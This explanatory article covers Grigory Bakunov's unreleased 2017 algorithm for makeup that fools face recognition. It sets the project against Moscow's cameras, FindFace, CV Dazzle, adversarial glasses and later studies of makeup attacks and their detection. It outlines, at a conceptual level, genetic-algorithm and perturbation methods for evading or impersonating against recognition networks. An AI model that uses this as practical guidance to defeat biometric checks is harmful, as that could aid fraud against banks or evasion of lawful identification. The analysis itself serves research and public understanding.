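# Grigory Bakunov's 2017 makeup algorithm against face recognition and his decision not to release it

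## Face recognition and Moscow's cameras in 2017

In 2017 Grigory Bakunov, then director of technology distribution at the Russian search company Yandex, described an algorithm he had developed as a side project. It designed makeup to stop face-recognition systems from identifying the wearer. He said that it worked but that he had shelved it because people could use it to deceive banks and the police, according to East-West Digital News' *Top Yandex engineer develops anti-facial recognition techology*.

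How hard it is to create makeup that defeats face recognition, and how much harm it could do, depends on which step of the recognition system it disrupts and what the system is used for.

### How a recognition system works

The first step is detection. A program searches the image for anything that looks like a face and draws a box around it, without yet identifying whose face it is. The software then aligns the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifting and scaling the face so that they sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, mention that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a Google system, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

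A neural network then turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called a face embedding. Developers train the network on a very large number of labelled photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. According to *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a surveillance scene starts as about two million pixel values, which the system reduces to 12,544 pixels in the aligned face, 512 numbers in the embedding, and a single score when it compares two embeddings.

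The last step is that comparison. In *FaceNet* (2015) the score is a squared distance: subtract one embedding from the other, number by number, square the differences and add them up. If the result is no larger than a chosen match threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. (Many systems compute a similarity instead, and then a match is a score above the threshold. The logic is the same.)

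Suppose an embedding had three numbers instead of 512, and a database held a photograph of Anna with the embedding (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and one of Boris with the embedding (0.8, 0.3, 0.1). A street camera films Anna, and the network turns her image into (0.3, 0.7, 0.5). The squared distance to her stored photograph is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.06. The squared distance to Boris's photograph is 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.57. With a match threshold of 0.10, the system reports Anna.

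Someone has to choose that threshold, and every choice involves a trade-off. *FaceNet* defines the validation rate as the share of same-person pairs that fall within the threshold, and the false accept rate as the share of different-person pairs that do. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

The tolerable false accept rate depends on the task. Verification checks whether a face belongs to the one person it is claimed to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, and takes one comparison. Identification compares an unknown face with every embedding in a database and, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, retrieves the most similar ones. If one pair of strangers in a million matched by mistake, this would be a minor worry for a phone, but a police camera that checked each passer-by against a watchlist of 10,000 faces and raised an alert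 at any match would give a false alert for roughly one innocent person in a hundred. An operator watching a busy street therefore has a reason to set a strict threshold, which makes the system easier to evade.

Searches on this scale are practical because the slow steps run only once for each face. *CipherFace* (2025) reports that with VGG-Face, an older network, detecting, aligning and embedding took 1.21 seconds per run, while comparison ran more than 800 times a second. A city can compute the embeddings of wanted people in advance and use its computing power for new faces.

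There are two places where a disguise can interfere. It can defeat detection, in which case the system never computes an embedding and has nothing to search with. Or it can leave detection working and shift the embedding, so that the system finds a face but gets the identity wrong. The second kind of disguise can serve two quite different aims. In evasion (some researchers write "dodging" or "obfuscation") the wearer wants the system to fail to recognise them. In impersonation the wearer wants it to take them for a particular other person. Anna's case, continued with invented numbers:

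| Anna's face as the camera sees it | Embedding | Squared distance to Anna's photograph | Squared distance to Boris's photograph | Result at a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No makeup | (0.3, 0.7, 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.57 | Match with Anna |
| Makeup for evasion | (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0.43 | No match |
| Makeup for impersonation | (0.7, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.54 | 0.03 | Match with Boris |

Evasion should generally be easier than impersonation, because Anna only has to move far enough from her own photograph, in any direction, to evade recognition, but has to land in one small region to impersonate Boris. A person on a police watchlist needs evasion. A thief at a bank's face check needs impersonation, since a customer whom the system fails to recognise gets no access. However, Kilany and Mahfouz point out that governments use face matching to catch people who apply for several passports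 or driving licences under different names, and such an applicant gains from evasion alone.

### FindFace and the city's cameras

Many Russians first encountered face recognition through FindFace, a dating app that went online on 18 February 2016. It matched a photograph of a stranger to their profile on VKontakte, the country's largest social network. Turovsky reported in *The end of privacy*, an investigation for the news site Meduza, that an advertising man, Maxim Perlin, built the app around an algorithm from N-Tech.Lab, a small Moscow start-up. Perlin said it had been downloaded more than 1.3 million times by the end of June 2016 and worked for about 70% of VKontakte users. The algorithm's embedding used only about 80 numbers per face, and the company's own specialists did not know what many of them meant. In a University of Washington contest in 2015, the algorithm recognised 73.3%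 of the required faces among 100,000 photographs, against 70.5% for Google's FaceNet, though it lost another test by 52% to 74.5%.

Within weeks people were using FindFace against women. A St Petersburg photographer, Yegor Tsvetkov, had matched random metro passengers to their profiles as an art project about the loss of privacy. Three days later users of the anonymous forum 2ch used the same idea to identify women they believed had acted in pornography or sold sex. They wrote to the women's husbands and friends, and posted pictures of the women with their children and parents. Turovsky found that in June a stranger used the app to contact a woman who had been secretly filmed in the toilet of a Moscow coffee shop. People also used FindFace in ways that few would object to. Residents of a St Petersburg apartment block, for example, identified two arsonists from lift-camera footage. When a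 television host asked Perlin what people could do if they did not want to be in the database, he said they could buy a premium account, which cost 459 rubles a month (about $7) and hid the subscriber's profile from searches.

By 2017 people were also using the app to identify opposition demonstrators. The website Je Suis Maidan published demonstrators' faces next to their social-media accounts, and its anonymous owners credited FindFace for the matches. Those exposed included people at the march that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny organised in Moscow on 12 June 2017, according to The Interpreter's *New Russian Facial-Recognition Tech May Fight Crime* (2017).

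In May 2016 N-Tech.Lab agreed with the Moscow city government to test the same algorithm on footage from the city's surveillance cameras. Artem Kukharenko, the company's founder, told Turovsky that the system would compare passers-by with a database of criminals and missing persons and alert a nearby police officer when it found a close match. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition startup to cover Moscow’s CCTV network* cited a Guardian report that the deal, then still in its final stages, involved a network of 150,000 cameras.

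Far fewer cameras than that were recognising faces in 2017. The Moscow Times later put the number at 1,500 for that year. The Bell, in *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology*, gives the same figure for cameras tested by the mayor's office, and adds that the city first used them at the 12 June protests. It also says that an anonymous blogger afterwards published protesters' photographs and personal data. This material need not have leaked from the city's system. Judging by The Interpreter's description, the pictures on Je Suis Maidan seem to have come at least partly from activists with their own cameras and from state media, and anyone could run a photograph through FindFace.

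Other counts differ. Police said 1,000 recognition cameras were on trial in residential courtyards from August 2017, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Police Detain Hundreds in 2 Years With Facial Recognition* (2019). *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by the human-rights group OVD-Info, reports that more than 3,000 cameras were connected to the recognition system by September 2017. Some of the gap may be due to growth over the summer, and some may be because the sources were counting different trials.

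The city made its public announcement on 28 September 2017, the date of TASS's *CCTV cameras in Moscow City connected to face identification system*. ict.az had reported on Bakunov's project about five weeks earlier, on 22 August, in *The colleague of "Yandex" came up with a makeup deceiving the algorithms* (2017). He cannot have been responding to the announcement, though by August anyone who followed Russian technology could have known about FindFace and the city's plans.

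The city's announcement made the system sound larger than it was. mos.ru's *Moscow has one of the world’s largest CCTV systems with face recognition* said that over 160,000 cameras were "connected" to face recognition. Artem Ermolaev, the head of the city's information technology department, said in Bloomberg News' *Moscow to deploy facial-recognition technology* (2017) that extending recognition to every camera would triple a surveillance budget of about 5 billion rubles ($86 million) a year, so the city would apply it selectively. Only a few thousand cameras were scanning for faces at any one time, according to The Verge's *Moscow says its new facial recognition CCTV has already led to six*, but the operators could switch the scanning from one district to another at will. Perhaps two or three cameras in a hundred were therefore scanning for faces at once, and a pedestrian could not tell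 which.

Recognition was probably poor, too, because street footage is grainy and the faces in it are small. In December 2016 Ermolaev had told another outlet that recognising even 60 to 70% of images in such conditions was extremely difficult and that 30% was "already cosmic". His department credited the pilot with more than 50 arrests. Ermolaev himself spoke of six, from two months of checks against a federal wanted list, so the two figures may cover different periods. If the true recognition rate was close to 30%, the cameras of 2017 missed most of the wanted people who walked past them without makeup. In a street test, a camera's failure to recognise someone wearing makeup therefore proves little unless the same camera recognises that person without it.

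### Two forerunners: CV Dazzle and the Carnegie Mellon glasses

East-West Digital News set Bakunov's makeup beside two earlier projects. They attacked different steps of the process.

Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and makeup designs, in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. He took the name from the bold patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War. Harvey writes in *CV Dazzle* that he meant the designs to defeat face detection, and he objects to journalists' reports that they were meant to defeat recognition. They targeted the Viola-Jones detector, then the standard one, which passes each patch of an image through 20 to 25 stages of scoring. It checks for patterns of light and dark typical of a face, such as dark areas around the eyes and under the nose, a steady nose bridge and left-right symmetry. To find the faces that the detector responded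 to most strongly, Harvey used a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidates, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. His designs reversed the pattern, with dark paint on light skin or light paint on dark skin, and hair across the nose bridge or an eye.

Harvey tested the first five looks against four versions of the detector, and they blocked it in 19 of the 20 combinations. The tests used still photographs with passport-style pose and lighting, and Harvey warns that other lighting would change the result. He says security systems replaced Viola-Jones with neural networks between about 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 he has advised people not to rely on the original designs. The researchers who made the glasses, however, still called Viola-Jones by far the dominant detector in 2016. There was no good reason to expect the 2010 patterns to work against an up-to-date system in Moscow in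 2017.

The glasses came from Carnegie Mellon University in 2016, and they went after recognition itself. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames that left the face visible but misled the neural network that named it. They built on an earlier method for finding small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Given a picture x, the method looks for the change r that minimises

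|f(x + r) − h| + κ|r|

where f(x + r) is the network's output for the altered picture, h is the output the attacker wants, and κ sets how heavily to penalise large, visible changes. Sharif and colleagues adapted this so that the change was something a person could print and wear.

Three of the researchers wore the frames themselves, and each evaded recognition at least 80% of the time. Their success at impersonation varied more. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, while another passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. The conditions favoured the attackers. In the main experiments, they knew the network's internals (a white-box attack). The two networks they fooled in person had been trained to recognise only 10 and 143 people, and assigned each image to one of those identities. Searching a police database with a camera image is a considerably different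 task, although the team also managed impersonation against a commercial system whose internals they did not know.

Sharif and colleagues wanted a disguise that bystanders would not notice and that a wearer could plausibly deny. They criticised Harvey's designs as too conspicuous, remarking that someone who wears heavy makeup to get past a bank's cameras may attract the attention of everyone else in the room. Bakunov's project used makeup, as Harvey had, but aimed to prevent identification, as the glasses did.

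## What Bakunov and the press said about the project

Bakunov described the project on the messaging service Telegram, apparently by 18 July 2017, when the newspaper Novaya Gazeta published a story headlined, in translation, "Yandex employee invented makeup that deceives face-recognition algorithms and wound up the project". The Moscow Times' *Moscow Activists Protest Widespread Facial Recognition With Face Paint* (2020) links to that story. The known details come from later reports that quote or paraphrase him. He appears never to have published code, a paper or test results.

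The project came about ten weeks before the city announced its camera system and five weeks after the 12 June protests. Bakunov's stated motive was general. He wrote that different people use face recognition for various purposes and that "it's impossible to move around Moscow avoiding cameras", in the translation that East-West Digital News printed. He was right about the cameras, though few of them recognised faces yet. Henni and Kozlov, in *Eastern Europe A Hotbed For Facial Recognition Tech*, present the makeup as an "antidote" to technologies like FindFace. That connection seems to be theirs, since Bakunov mentions cameras but never the app in the remarks they and others quote.

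### From a photograph to a painted face

Bakunov wrote that "an easy but effective algorithm" had come together very fast, and that the service could offer "futuristic makeup" consisting of just a few lines on the face. East-West Digital News quotes him but doesn't explain how the algorithm worked. Only ict.az, an Azerbaijani technology site, describes the method, in two sentences of rough English. In its account, a genetic algorithm started from an original photograph and selected a new image by "anti-similarity". A makeup artist turned the result into a plan, and someone then applied the makeup to a model's face.

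"Anti-similarity" presumably means searching for the image that a recognition system scores as least like the original, which is evasion. None of the reports mentions trying to match another specific person's face, as impersonation would require.

A genetic algorithm suits the job because it needs only a score for each candidate. The programmer can treat the network as a closed box that takes in a picture and gives out a number, whereas the Carnegie Mellon researchers, in their main experiments, used the network's internals to work out how to change the picture. A basic genetic algorithm is also short and easy to write, and free face-recognition networks were available by 2017, so Bakunov's remark about speed is believable.

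The following example shows how such a search could work. Its numbers are invented because the reports do not give Bakunov's scoring rule, the recognition system he used or the number of people he tested.

In the earlier example, Anna's stored photograph has the embedding (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and the match threshold is 0.10. If a design can have up to four marks, it can be written as four digits, with 1 for a mark that is present and 0 for one that is absent, so 0110 has only the second and third marks. The program draws each design on a copy of Anna's photograph, computes the new embedding and measures its squared distance from the original, where larger is better. The program starts with four random designs.

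| Round | Design | Where it came from | Embedding | Squared distance from Anna's photograph | Kept for breeding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | Random | (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.02 | No |
| 1 | 0110 | Random | (0.4, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.06 | Yes |
| 1 | 0001 | Random | (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) | 0.05 | Yes |
| 1 | 1100 | Random | (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.01 | No |
| 2 | 0101 | First half of 0110, second half of 0001 | (0.4, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.12 | Yes |
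| 2 | 1010 | First half of 0001, second half of 0110, then one random change | (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) | 0.03 | No |
| 3 | 0111 | 0101 with one random change | (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.22 | Best so far |

None of the random designs gets past the threshold. Combining the two best produces 0101, which does. The other combination, after a random change, is worse than both its parents, and the program drops it. In the third round, one random change to 0101 nearly doubles the distance.

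Continuing past 0.12 makes sense because two pictures of the same person rarely give identical embeddings. In the earlier example, Anna's bare face on a street camera was already 0.06 away from her own photograph. A similar variation in the wrong direction could bring a design at 0.12 back under the threshold.

A program could try all 16 designs that are possible with four marks, but 40 marks allow about a trillion. Breeding new designs from the better ones is then much faster than trying them all, although it may miss the best design. Because the search starts at random, two runs on the same photograph can produce different designs, which may be what "unique random makeup" means in ict.az's story.

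The example assumes that the program drew marks on the original photograph. According to ict.az, the algorithm "selected a new image", which could also mean that it searched through altered or entirely different faces. The artist would then have done much of the designing, because he or she would have had to work out how to use paint to make the model look more like the chosen image.

Either way, the algorithm had scored a digital picture, not the painted face, and the 0.22 in the example belongs to that picture. Paint does not reproduce screen colours exactly, an artist may simplify a design, and a living face turns and changes expression. The painted face would have its own embedding, which might be 0.30 from the original or 0.07. To find out, the team would have had to photograph the painted model and run the software again.

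Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel later took this step by having a makeup artist copy software-generated designs onto participants and then testing them in person, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers use makeup to elude facial recognition via novel black-box attack*. The nearest equivalent for Bakunov's project is a photograph that East-West Digital News credits to him and captions "Testing the anti-face recognition technology". Some sort of test probably took place, but no result accompanies the picture.

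### How the story spread

The English quotations come from Russia Beyond The Headlines, which covers Russia for foreign readers. East-West Digital News republished its story as a syndication partner, so the two count as one report.

The story that ict.az ran on 22 August looks like a translation of a Russian article. Its headline closely follows Novaya Gazeta's, with "colleague" where the Russian has "employee". It says Bakunov "decided to minimize the project", and the verb in Novaya Gazeta's headline, *svernul*, can mean either winding up a project or minimising a window on a computer screen. One sentence ends in a stray "reports", where the name of another outlet has evidently dropped out. The story also garbles Bakunov's closing remark, saying that the likelihood of people using the makeup "is not too great for good, but for other purposes". If the "not" is moved, the remark says that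 the chance of people using it for something other than good was too great. East-West Digital News quotes him as saying something very similar, so both versions probably go back to the same Russian sentence. The story's description of the method may therefore have come from Novaya Gazeta or another Russian outlet, and a translator this careless could have distorted it.

Later coverage added nothing about the project. The feature by Henni and Kozlov reuses quotations from East-West Digital News, where Henni is chief editor. The Moscow Times mentioned the project in one sentence of a 2020 article about activists who painted their faces to protest against the cameras. *Facial Recognition and cybercrime* (2024), from the video-surveillance company Trassir, also retells it briefly. That article describes CV Dazzle as patterned clothing, although it consists of makeup and hairstyles, which suggests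 that the writer did not check the original projects.

The versions differ on several points:

| Report | Who made it | What it produced | What the makeup prevented | Where Bakunov said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East-West Digital News | Bakunov, though he says "we decided" | A service offering makeup | Identification | Telegram |
| ict.az | A project team, with a makeup artist | A service designing "unique random makeup" | The face "being detected" | Not stated |
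| Henni and Kozlov | Bakunov, with the same "we" in a quotation | A service offering makeup | Identification | "A media interview" |
| The Moscow Times | An unnamed Yandex employee | "A makeup pattern" | Recognition | Not stated |
| Trassir | Bakunov | An algorithm designing "unique random makeup" | The face "being identified" | Not stated |

The choice between "detected" and "identified" matters most. If the makeup only shifted the embedding, an operator could store the new embedding and follow the same painted person from camera to camera, but not if the system never found a face. The ict.az and Trassir descriptions of the makeup are otherwise almost the same, so the disagreement may come from translation. "Identified" fits the method better, because a program has to find two faces before it can measure their similarity. A search for makeup that defeats detection would need a different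 score, such as the detector's confidence that a face is present.

The Moscow Times describes a single makeup pattern, but this is probably a loose summary, since Bakunov spoke of a "service" and the reports from 2017 all describe one. The difference also matters in practice. Anyone could copy a single pattern from a photograph, but it might work only on the face it was designed for. A generator could produce a new design for each customer.

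The accounts differ on whether Bakunov worked alone or with a team, but this is less important, and both versions could be true. He could have written the algorithm himself and worked with an artist and a model. The difference would matter more if the other participants had spoken publicly, because they could confirm or correct his story, but no report includes their names.

Henni and Kozlov attribute a sentence to the "media interview", but East-West Digital News attributes the same sentence, word for word, to Telegram, so there was probably no separate interview. Nothing in the coverage suggests that anyone asked Bakunov which system he had fooled or how often.

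### Whether the makeup worked

All of these reports rely solely on Bakunov's own account. It is reasonable evidence that the project existed, that the team painted at least one person and that he liked the outcome, which ict.az calls "an impressive result". He was a senior employee of a technology company and presumably knew how to run a photograph through recognition software. Nothing in the record suggests that he invented the story. But his decision to stop is weak evidence that the project succeeded, because he would also have stopped a disappointing side project, and an inventor risks nothing by saying that an unreleased invention was too dangerous to sell.

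It is also unclear what he meant when he wrote that the makeup could "trick smart cameras". He may have meant that the software he had used for the search no longer matched the digital design to the original photograph. That would be a modest achievement, since the search was meant to produce such a design. A more impressive possibility is that the same software failed to match a photograph of the painted model. He may also have tried the makeup against other software or a working street camera. Only a test on a street camera would address the problem he started from, and no report describes one.

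A small test could easily have misled him, too. By its promoter's own figure, FindFace worked for about 70% of VKontakte users. If Bakunov had painted one model, searched for the model's profile on FindFace and found nothing, there would have been roughly a three-in-ten chance of the same result without any makeup. Ten failures with ten different people would have been far more convincing, as the chance of that happening without makeup is about six in a million. So would one failure with a model whom the app had reliably found bare-faced a minute earlier. (There is no evidence that he used FindFace; a comparable check would be necessary with any system.)

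Others retold the story with increasing confidence but no new evidence. Bakunov wrote that the makeup "could trick" cameras. By 2020 The Moscow Times was reporting as fact that it had "blocked" recognition algorithms, and Trassir put it first in a list of cases meant to show that such systems can be fooled. Judging by his testimony, Bakunov most likely had designs that fooled the software on his own computer, perhaps including one on a painted face. His account does not show whether they would have worked on a different system or on a Moscow street.

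## What experiments show about makeup and face recognition

Bakunov may never have tested his makeup on software other than his own or on a moving face. Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University and the Japanese company NEC, did both in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021). They designed makeup using one network and tested it against another, on people walking down a corridor.

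### The corridor test

The researchers put 20 participants, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28, on the system's watchlist. They used FaceNet on a frontal photograph of each participant to find which parts of the face mattered most for recognition. They added digital makeup to those parts until FaceNet no longer recognised the picture, and a makeup artist then copied the design onto the participant. They allowed only everyday colours and techniques, so the makeup looked nothing like Bakunov's "futuristic" lines.

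The corridor system used ArcFace, a newer network that had not been used to design the makeup. Two cameras recorded ten frames a second, and the system raised an alert only after seven matching frames, to limit false alarms. Each participant walked the corridor three times, once with a bare face, once in the designed makeup, and once in natural-looking makeup chosen at random.

| | Bare face | Random makeup | Designed makeup |
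|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a match, all participants | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| Participants with at least seven matching frames | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The percentages count only frames in which the system detected a face, so the makeup was defeating recognition, not detection. The last row follows from the rates the researchers list for each participant.

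The random makeup served as a control, because any makeup changes a face and could lower recognition by itself. It lowered the system's recognition rate by about 14 percentage points, and the design of the other makeup accounts for a further 32. The random makeup scored slightly higher than the designed makeup on the researchers' measure of colour intensity (2.85 against 2.64), so heavier makeup does not explain the difference. In still digital pictures, ArcFace recognised every participant in random makeup and none in the designed makeup.

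The individual results are more relevant to Bakunov because he may have painted only one model. One woman's match rate fell from 34.74% of frames to 4.39% in random makeup, too few frames for an alert. Three other participants matched slightly more often in random makeup than with bare faces. If makeup affected Bakunov's model as it did the first woman, almost any design would have made his algorithm appear to work. To rule that out, he would have needed to test the same model in makeup the algorithm had not chosen, and no report mentions such a comparison.

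### From frames to alerts

Even at a match rate of 1.22% per frame, the chance of being matched grows as a camera records more frames. If frames were independent, the chance of at least one match in n frames would be 1 − 0.9878ⁿ, or about 22% for 20 frames and 71% for 100, which these cameras record in ten seconds. A system that raised an alert at the first match would therefore catch most wearers who stayed in view that long. If it required seven matches, the chance of an alert in 100 independent frames would be about one in 4,000.

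Real frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same pose in nearly the same light, so a match in one makes a match in the next more likely. Take an extreme case in which the 100 frames consist of ten groups of ten identical frames:

| 100 frames at 1.22% each | At least one match | At least seven matches |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 71% | 0.02% |
| Ten groups of ten identical frames | 12% | 12% |

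Clumping makes the camera less likely to get any match, because it effectively has ten tries instead of 100. But matches then come ten at a time, so a rule requiring seven matches protects the wearer no more than a rule requiring one. Real video falls somewhere between the two rows.

Results also varied between people. The system never matched 12 of the 20 participants in the designed makeup, but it matched one man in 5.22% of frames, the highest rate in the group. That is 6 of 115 frames, one short of an alert. At his rate, another 100 frames would trigger an alert about 27% of the time, even if the frames were independent. Each person also walked only once, so the absence of alerts is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true alert rate were 14% per walk, 20 walks would still produce no alerts about one time in 20. Someone who passed such cameras every day could not rely on the makeup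 to stay hidden.

### Passing for someone else

A thief would have to impersonate someone to get past a bank's face check, and none of this shows that makeup makes that possible. Chen, Dantcheva and colleagues studied impersonation in *Spoofing Faces Using Makeup* (February 2017), months before Bakunov described his project. They collected 107 makeup transformations from YouTube tutorials in which women made themselves up as celebrities. The women were trying to convince human viewers and used no algorithm.

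A commercial face matcher rated people as more similar to the celebrities they were imitating after they put on makeup. Similarity scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.61 before the makeup and from 0.13 to 0.77 after it. Chen and colleagues also searched for each celebrity in a database that also held 13,120 photographs of other people. In one case, makeup moved the right celebrity from 1,880th place to first, but in another it moved her from 745th to 1,331st.

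Even with a better rank, a made-up face can't be used to open a bank account as someone else unless its score also clears the match threshold. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020), in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, measured how often that happened with the same collection of images. With the threshold set to accept 1% of ordinary strangers by mistake, a commercial system accepted 17% of the made-up faces as their targets. When that error rate was set to 0.1%, the system accepted 6.3% of the made-up faces, and at 0.001% it accepted none.

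Skill changes those figures a great deal. In *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited*, Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues (2021) collected pictures of highly skilled artists who had used makeup to look like other people, again without an algorithm. They tested impersonation by checking whether each artist in makeup matched the target, and evasion by checking whether the artist no longer matched their own bare face.

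| False accept rate | Evasion, ArcFace | Evasion, commercial system | Impersonation, ArcFace | Impersonation, commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 71% | 90% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 77% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.01% | 88% | 90% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.001% | 96% | 98% | 10% | 20% |

A stricter threshold makes evasion easier, as on the street, but impersonation harder, so a bank can defend itself by demanding a closer match.

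Because the researchers chose artists who publish their best work, the table shows what unusually talented artists can do. With ordinary makeup, the systems missed at most about 1% of wearers at a false accept rate of 0.1%. But if a gifted artist can evade ArcFace without an algorithm, any success Bakunov had with one painted model might have owed more to his makeup artist than to his program.

### Newer networks and real skin

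Much of the recent research on "adversarial makeup" involves no cosmetics. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025), for example, concerns photographs shared online, to which software can add makeup. Such results may not carry over even to other software. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined 13 methods of protecting photographs and found that most of the tests fed the network a whole picture or a roughly cropped face, whereas deployed systems align the face first.

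When Parlayıcı and colleagues put protected photographs through a realistic alignment step, a standard method lost 56% of its measured protection and a more robust one lost 7%. Against three modern networks that were not used in the design, the losses grew to 90–98% and 20–69%, respectively. An algorithm like Bakunov's could have had the same problem if it scored whole photographs, because it would have picked designs suited to an input that no street camera system uses.

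A design loses more of its effect when it is painted onto skin. Wei, Yu and Zhao write in *Face De-Identification* (2026) that a physical disguise has to remain effective after lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and video compression have altered the image that reaches the recognition network. They add that the field still lacks standard tests using video from several angles.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested face patterns both in edited photographs and in real paint. They optimised simple patterns of stripes and chevrons, perhaps the closest published designs to Bakunov's "few lines", and had an AI image generator add them to photographs of faces. The best pattern cut accuracy to 26%, averaged over ten recognition networks. They then painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, in five poses and at two distances. Most of the effect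 was lost in real paint, where accuracy was 80.2% with the same pattern, compared with 94.9% for a random pattern and 99.5% for bare faces.

Accuracy varied widely among the ten networks. Two versions of FaceNet recognised painted faces only 49% and 55% of the time, while five networks, including all three built on the newer transformer design, stayed above 90%.

Guetta and colleagues reported 1.22% and Borsukiewicz and colleagues in Luxembourg 80.2%, partly because the first team designed makeup for each face while the second looked for one pattern that would work on everybody. The test conditions probably matter at least as much. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took sharp, well-lit photographs of people holding still, and nearly every bare face matched by a wide margin. Their makeup lowered the similarity scores, but often not enough to cross the threshold. In Guetta's corridor test, the system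 failed to recognize people in more than half of the frames even without makeup, so the same drop in similarity would have hidden many more faces. Makeup may therefore work better against a mediocre street camera than against a good one.

Several painted participants also found that their phones would not unlock. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use an especially strict threshold, but they did not test this systematically. A strict threshold would fit the pattern in the 2021 table.

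### Defences, and the problem of trust

Operators can look for the makeup itself. Rathgeb and colleagues trained a detector to compare the face in front of the camera with the stored photograph of the person the user claims to be, and it separated impostors from genuine users with an error rate of 0.7%. A similar detector given only the face in front of the camera had an error rate of 39%, not much better than guessing. This defence suits a bank, where every customer claims an identity, but not a street camera, because pedestrians don't claim one.

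*Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (Taraghi, Aghaei and Ebrahimi Moghaddam, 2026) presents a detector that needs only one image. On a new collection of 853 disguised and 719 undisguised faces, its average error was 8.97%. This is an advance, but a similar error rate on a busy street would mean stopping many innocent people. The disguises also included latex and silicone, so the result does not measure how well the detector would spot a few painted lines.

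A simpler response is to retrain the recognition network. John Magee, a computer scientist at Clark University, told Communications of the ACM that once somebody announces makeup that breaks a system, its developers can use examples to train it to recognise the wearers. Erik Learned-Miller of the University of Massachusetts said in the same article that a surveillance operator may also have information such as hair colour, phone records and card payments.

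In August 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier worried that clothes sold as protection against face recognition were mostly "security theater". In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, on his site Schneier on Security, he argued that nobody has reason to trust them without serious testing, and that even a product that passes a test may stop working when the software changes. The 2026 face-paint results support the second point. The same pattern hid people from FaceNet about half the time but from the strongest network in fewer than 3% of comparisons, and a person on the street cannot tell which network a camera uses.

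### Judging a 2017 system by later tests

These experiments make Bakunov's basic claim believable. His software was probably of FaceNet's generation, which has proved easiest to fool. The corridor test also shows that a design made with one network can work against another, so he would not have needed access to the city's software to produce a useful design.

These experiments cannot show that Bakunov's algorithm produced makeup that worked. Guetta and colleagues chose makeup by a different method, and their success was specific to their designs and their artist. The Luxembourg team's patterns looked more like his, but lost most of their effect on real skin. A design that scored well on Bakunov's screen could have performed anywhere between those two results on a real face, or no better than random paint.

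Moscow's cameras probably missed most bare faces anyway, which would have made it harder to measure the effect of Bakunov's algorithm. To separate that effect from the weakness of the cameras and the skill of his artist, he would have needed several people, repeated walks, and a set of random designs for comparison, all of which the corridor study had.

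## Bakunov's reason for withholding it, and what happened afterwards

Bakunov said he stopped because "the chance that someone might use it for nefarious purposes was too high," in East-West Digital News's translation. The banks and the police appear only in the reporter's paraphrase, so we don't have his own account of how the makeup would deceive either. ict.az adds that he attributed the decision to conscience, but its English is garbled. Neither site gives the Russian wording, so an argument about the decision shouldn't depend on a single phrase.

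Almost any disguise is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, so that alone can't settle whether to sell one. Bakunov's conclusion follows only if the makeup worked, wrongdoers would have used it, withholding the service from the market would have kept it from them, and the harm avoided was greater than the loss to people who wanted privacy.

The experiments leave open whether the makeup worked. If it didn't, withholding it prevented little crime. Selling it could still have done damage, because a protester who trusted it might have gone to a march they would otherwise have avoided. Bakunov didn't give this reason, though it is a good one for holding back an untested product.

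### What a criminal could have done with it

Suppose the makeup did work, in the sense that a camera system no longer matched the wearer to his or her own photograph. Its value to a criminal would then depend on the crime:

| Wrongdoer | What the disguise has to do | Would makeup for evasion help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted person passing a street camera | Prevent a match with the watchlist | Yes |
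| Robber filmed inside a bank | Prevent police from matching the footage later | Yes, but so would a mask |
| Thief opening an account in a stranger's name | Produce a match with the stranger | No |
| Known fraudster applying again with a false document | Prevent a match with the bank's list of fraudsters, but still match the document's photograph | Only if the photograph shows the same makeup |

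The reports don't specify which bank crime Bakunov meant. WeLiveSecurity's *Face value* describes how banks match a live face to a trusted source when opening an account remotely. Evading recognition alone would not get someone through that check.

His algorithm could have been more useful to a thief than his makeup. To impersonate Boris in the earlier example, a programmer would change a line or two so that the program kept the designs closest to Boris's photograph instead of those furthest from Anna's. Applying the resulting design to skin would still be hard. But the worry about banks is a better objection to publishing the code than to selling makeup, and Bakunov spoke of a service.

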